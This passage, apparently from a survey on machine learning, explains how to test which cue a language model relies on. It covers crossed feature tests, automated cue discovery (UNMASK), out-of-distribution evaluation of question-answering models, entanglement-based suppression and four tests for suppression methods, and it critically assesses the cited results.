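Another way to encourage a model to encode information about more than the next token is to train it to recognise its own future internal states. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) tried this in a small language model split into two blocks. Each block has its own loss, and no gradient passes between them, so the first block needs an objective that makes its output useful to the second. They tried a contrastive objective, in which the block must pick the true later state from a set of candidates. They hoped this would require information about how the text continues.

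At first, the wrong candidates came from other positions in the same text. A transformer's internal states contain information about position, so the block could find the right candidate by its position and ignore what the text was about. The contrastive loss fell to about 0.28 nats, compared with 8.3 for random guessing. But the whole model's next-token loss stalled at about 7.25, compared with about 2.9 when the first block was trained with an ordinary next-token loss.

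Moon and colleagues then took the wrong candidates from the same position in other texts, so position alone could get the contrastive loss no lower than about 2.8 nats. They also added a next-token loss to stop the block from discarding the content altogether. The contrastive loss still fell to about 0.5 nats, because the states also contained enough information to identify their document. The block could pick the candidate from the same document, still without predicting anything about the future. This shortcut wasn't local, because a document's identity is a property of the whole text.

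With this second version, the model's final loss was 0.154 nats higher than with ordinary training of the whole network. The gap was 0.028 nats when the first block had only a next-token loss, and 0.017 when that block also predicted the token after next. Moon and colleagues think a contrastive objective might still work if the wrong candidates ruled out both shortcuts at once. It isn't obvious how to choose such candidates, since a text has only one state at each position for a given layer.

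## Testing what a model relies on

To tell whether a suppression method has worked, one has to find out which rule the model now follows, and accuracy often can't settle that. As with the pictures of stars and moons, two rules that give the same answer on every test case get the same score, however many cases there are. (Cutting off the earlier text shows whether a prediction needs distant context, but not which rule the model applies to it.)

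To turn "The dog has eaten" into the question "Has the dog eaten?", a model could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These rules give different results for "The dog that has eaten is asleep". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Has the dog that eaten is asleep?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Is the dog that has eaten asleep?" In the version of this task in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), the training data and the ordinary test contain only sentences for which both rules give the same result, so a model that follows either rule scores 100%. On sentences for which the results differ, a model that moves the first auxiliary scores 0%, and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary scores 100%.

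Models that differ only in their random seed can learn different rules. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports results for models trained on this task with 80 seeds. With some mixtures of training data, scores clustered near 0% and near 100%. An average over seeds can hide this split. On one mixture, the scores of three-layer models centred on about 70%, so they applied the rules inconsistently, while most six-layer models reached 100% and a few scored 0%.

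### Crossing a cue with the intended feature

To separate two rules, a tester needs cases in which the cue and the intended feature lead to different answers. Suppose that a classifier has to tell code from prose, but all the code in its training data has Spanish text and all the prose is English. The label for Spanish code is X and the label for English prose is Y. Crossing language with content gives four cells:

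| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | X (in training) | X by language, Y by content |
| English | Y by language, X by content | Y (in training) |

If two binary features always agree in the training data, we can tell which one a classifier uses only by testing it on the two combinations where they disagree. For subject-verb agreement, the corresponding cases are phrases like "the keys to the cabinet" and "the key to the cabinets", where the subject and the nearest noun differ in number.

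In 2026, researchers ran 1,326 contests of this kind on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They paired 37 features, which ranged from a passage's language to whether it contained a false claim. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could fill all four cells, and the researchers trained on each of these twice, once with the correlation in each direction. They fine-tuned the whole model to answer X or Y and also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations. In the example above, the fine-tuned model relied on language.

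They scored each contest by the log-odds in favour of one feature, averaged over the two missing cells. Both cells are needed because a model may favour the answer X whatever the passage. That preference makes the model look more reliant on language when the passage is Spanish prose and less reliant by the same amount when it is English code, so averaging cancels it out.

One number per feature predicted most of the results, much as chess ratings predict games. If s is a feature's strength, the average log-odds in favour of feature A over feature B are roughly

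s(A) − s(B)

Strengths fitted with one pair left out predicted that pair's winner correctly 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. Differences in length, topic or paragraph layout predicted the winner about as well as chance.

For probes, a feature's strength depends mostly on how far it moves the model's average activations. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that Spanish adds a vector u to the activations and English subtracts it, while code adds v and prose subtracts it. The training classes then lie at u + v and −(u + v), and a simple probe measures how far a passage lies along u + v. Spanish prose lies at u − v, so its score is

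(u − v) · (u + v) = |u|² − |v|²

The probe relies on language if u is longer than v, and on content if v is longer. Fine-tuning followed this pattern less closely. The correlation between strength and the difference in activations was 0.63 using the average over the passage and 0.85 using the position just before the answer.

Language and replacing letters with digits were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. A classifier that had learned to rely on emotional tone still relied on it when every sentence in the passage was false. A lie detector trained on examples that also differ in style may therefore learn to detect the style instead.

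The ranking was similar in other models. The probe strengths for four other models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the original ones on 100 pairs. The correlations for fine-tuning were 0.82 to 0.92. The safety-related features, especially harmful advice, grew stronger in a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped fine-tuned models learn it, but hardly affected the probes.

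The prediction is less reliable when two features are about equally strong. About 40% of those fine-tuning runs ended with a model that gave nearly the same answer to every input. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on, and so did reversing the direction of the correlation for a few pairs. The person who ran the study had AI write most of the code, and thinks that at least one conclusion is probably wrong but that the overall account has about an 80% chance of being right.

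In a further experiment, the researchers added one of the missing cells to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested on the other. This corrected the model's predictions on the other cell in 69% of cases, but consistently failed when the gap in strength between the features exceeded about 12.7 nats. The result matters for choosing tests, since a model trained on one kind of misleading case can do well on that kind and still follow the cue in the other.

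### Finding the cues automatically

A crossed test requires someone to name the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, try to automate this step for text classifiers. Their main task, judging how a second sentence relates to a first, is the one in which "not" was a cue for contradiction. The language model GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether the second sentence contains "not", "never" or a similar word.

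The next stage tests whether the pattern predicts a label. In the sample, 53% of the pairs with a negation in the second sentence were contradictions, compared with about 28% of those without, an odds ratio of 2.86. To pass, a pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in the sample and again on held-out data. Of 625 candidates, 10 remained at the end of the procedure.

The classifier might not use any of these patterns, so the last stage tests whether it does. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. The line of code checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the label without being told what it should be. The pattern counts as confirmed if the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

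The procedure confirmed 9 of the 10 cues on BERT and 6 on RoBERTa. Removing word overlap had the largest effect, lowering the probability that the second sentence follows by up to 15 points. The cue with the highest odds ratio (10.01), a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, was not confirmed on either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this example supports it only weakly, because they had only 27 usable pairs and the average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the confirmed cues.

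Sentiment classification served as a control, because words like "excellent" predict a positive label by expressing what the task measures. The procedure confirmed none of the 13 sentiment cues it could test as a shortcut. The rewritten reviews kept their sentiment, so a model could still reach the same answer from the other words.

On toxic comments, however, the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which the procedure also listed as spurious, even though an insult is often part of what makes a comment toxic. The intervention can show that a classifier relies on a word, but a person has to decide whether it should. Edits can also make a comment milder without changing its label, and they often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect of a single cue may be too large.

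A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the right label and 98 removed the pattern. In the toxicity data, the procedure found mentions of six of the eight demographic groups that annotators had marked, but missed "male" and "female". It can't find a cue such as writing style unless a short line of code can detect it. Still, retraining BERT's last layer on examples balanced by the cues it found raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as a published result of 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

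### New datasets with old shortcuts

It takes less work to test a model on another dataset for the same task and hope that the shortcuts no longer work there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, tested this approach for question answering, where a model has to find the answer in a passage. They ranked ten models trained on the SQuAD dataset by accuracy on each of five other datasets and, separately, by reliance on five known shortcuts. One of these shortcuts is a short-distance cue, the tendency of the answer to be close to words from the question.

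The method in *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model relies on a shortcut. It splits SQuAD's own test questions into those that the shortcut can solve and those that it can't, then computes the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups. For the distance cue, the drop ranged from 4.1% for a large model to 11.6% for a small one.

The table compares the two rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The last column, from a separate experiment, shows how much the same kind of model relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, on average, when trained on each dataset.

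| Dataset | Agreement between rankings (τ) | Drop after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

A τ of 0.09 means that accuracy on NaturalQuestions put only about 55% of the pairs of models in the same order as shortcut reliance did. An ordinary test on SQuAD did much better. The differences among the top four rows are less convincing, because ten models make only 45 pairs, and τ rises from 0.70 to 0.81 if two or three of those pairs change order.

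A new dataset can share the old one's shortcuts. If people write questions for two datasets in similar ways, answers in both may be close to the question's words, and a model that exploits this will do well on both. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA depended on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD. Some of the drop in scores on questions that a shortcut can't solve may occur because those questions are harder. TriviaQA also shows that a dataset that is poor for training can still be good for testing. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual text formats of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions make them poor tests, because the scores partly reflect how well a model handles the format.

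Average accuracy can also hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose a cue is right in 90% of a new dataset's examples. A model that follows the cue might score 95% on those examples and 20% on the rest. Its average of 87.5% would beat a model that scores 85% on both groups. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on unfamiliar data too, which people have taken to mean that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that pooling different kinds of examples can produce this pattern by itself.

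### Predicting when suppression will help

Once a test has found a cue, developers have to decide whether suppressing it is worth the cost. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes looking inside the model first. One linear probe learns to predict the label and another learns to predict the cue. Each probe has a weight vector, and the entanglement is the absolute cosine similarity between the two:

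|w₁ · w₂| / (|w₁| |w₂|)

Entanglement is 0 if the vectors for the cue and the label are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. A model can represent a cue clearly and still have low entanglement if the two vectors are close to right angles.

Singh fine-tuned two models with about a billion parameters each on data in which 99% of examples contained a cue. In two settings, the task was to judge sentiment. Negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case, or each review began with "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" depending on its label. In the third, word overlap indicated whether one sentence followed from another. One remedy penalised entanglement during training. The other trained the model twice, giving more weight the second time to examples it had got wrong the first time. These are the accuracies on test data in which the cue was absent or unrelated to the label:

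| Cue and model | Ordinary training | Entanglement penalty | Training twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals, Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker, Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker, Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap, Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap, Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

The penalty helped with capitals and word overlap, but not with the speaker labels, where entanglement after ordinary training was below 0.01. Training twice did little for capitals, probably because the cue worked too well. The first Llama model made only 7 mistakes in 10,000 training examples, which left almost nothing to reweight.

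The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which is a strange coincidence, and the comparison of remedies comes from a single seed. In Singh's plots, entanglement during training is also roughly 0.1 for both the speaker labels and word overlap, so it isn't clear that a developer could have used the measure to decide in advance which one to suppress. The speaker cue also did harm, since accuracy was still 14.0 points lower for Llama and 11.5 points lower for Gemma when it was absent. Training twice reduced both gaps by about two points. Low entanglement may therefore mean that this particular penalty won't help, while other remedies still could.

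### Four tests for a suppression method

A method that suppresses a cue needs at least four tests: cases where the cue misleads, cases where it gives the right answer, cases without it, and ordinary data. Take a task with two equally common answers, and suppose that the cue is present in all ordinary data and right 95% of the time. Four simple models would get these scores:

| Model | Cue misleads | Cue is right | No cue | Ordinary data |
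|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | 0% | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| Does the opposite of the cue | 100% | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the intended rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three models each average 50% across the first two columns, so the total score alone can't distinguish them on a test with equal numbers of misleading and helpful cases.

Cases where a cue suggests the wrong answer test whether the model still follows that cue. For subject-verb agreement, one example is "the keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun is singular but the verb should be plural. A high score on these cases isn't enough to show that the model has learned the correct rule, since it can also score well by reversing the cue or by giving the answer associated with the cue less often in general.

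Testing a model on cases where the cue is right reveals this kind of overcorrection. Ravuru and Srivastava give an example with LEACE, a method that erases directions from a model's activations. On sentence pairs where high word overlap was misleading, LEACE raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 80.5% to 94.9%. On high-overlap pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, accuracy fell from over 97% to 59.0%. A smaller drop can be harmless if the model only loses an advantage it shouldn't have had. Comparing the score with the score on cases without the cue helps to distinguish a harmless drop from overcorrection, because a model that merely ignores an irrelevant cue should do about equally well on both.

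Cases without the cue, such as "the keys often", test whether the model has learned the intended rule. If it has not, suppressing the cue will leave it with no reliable rule to use, as with the maths graders that remained poor after averaging had removed the user's opinion. The cases with and without the cue need to be similar in length and difficulty, since otherwise a low score may have nothing to do with the cue.

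Tests on ordinary data show whether erasing a feature has harmed the model's performance in other ways. LEACE lowered BERT's score on the standard test of sentence pairs by about 15 points. When Ravuru and Srivastava used it to erase sentiment words, which are relevant to judging film reviews, accuracy on those reviews fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. All four tests should also cover several training runs, with each run's scores reported separately, because the question-forming models learned opposite rules from the same data when only the seed changed.
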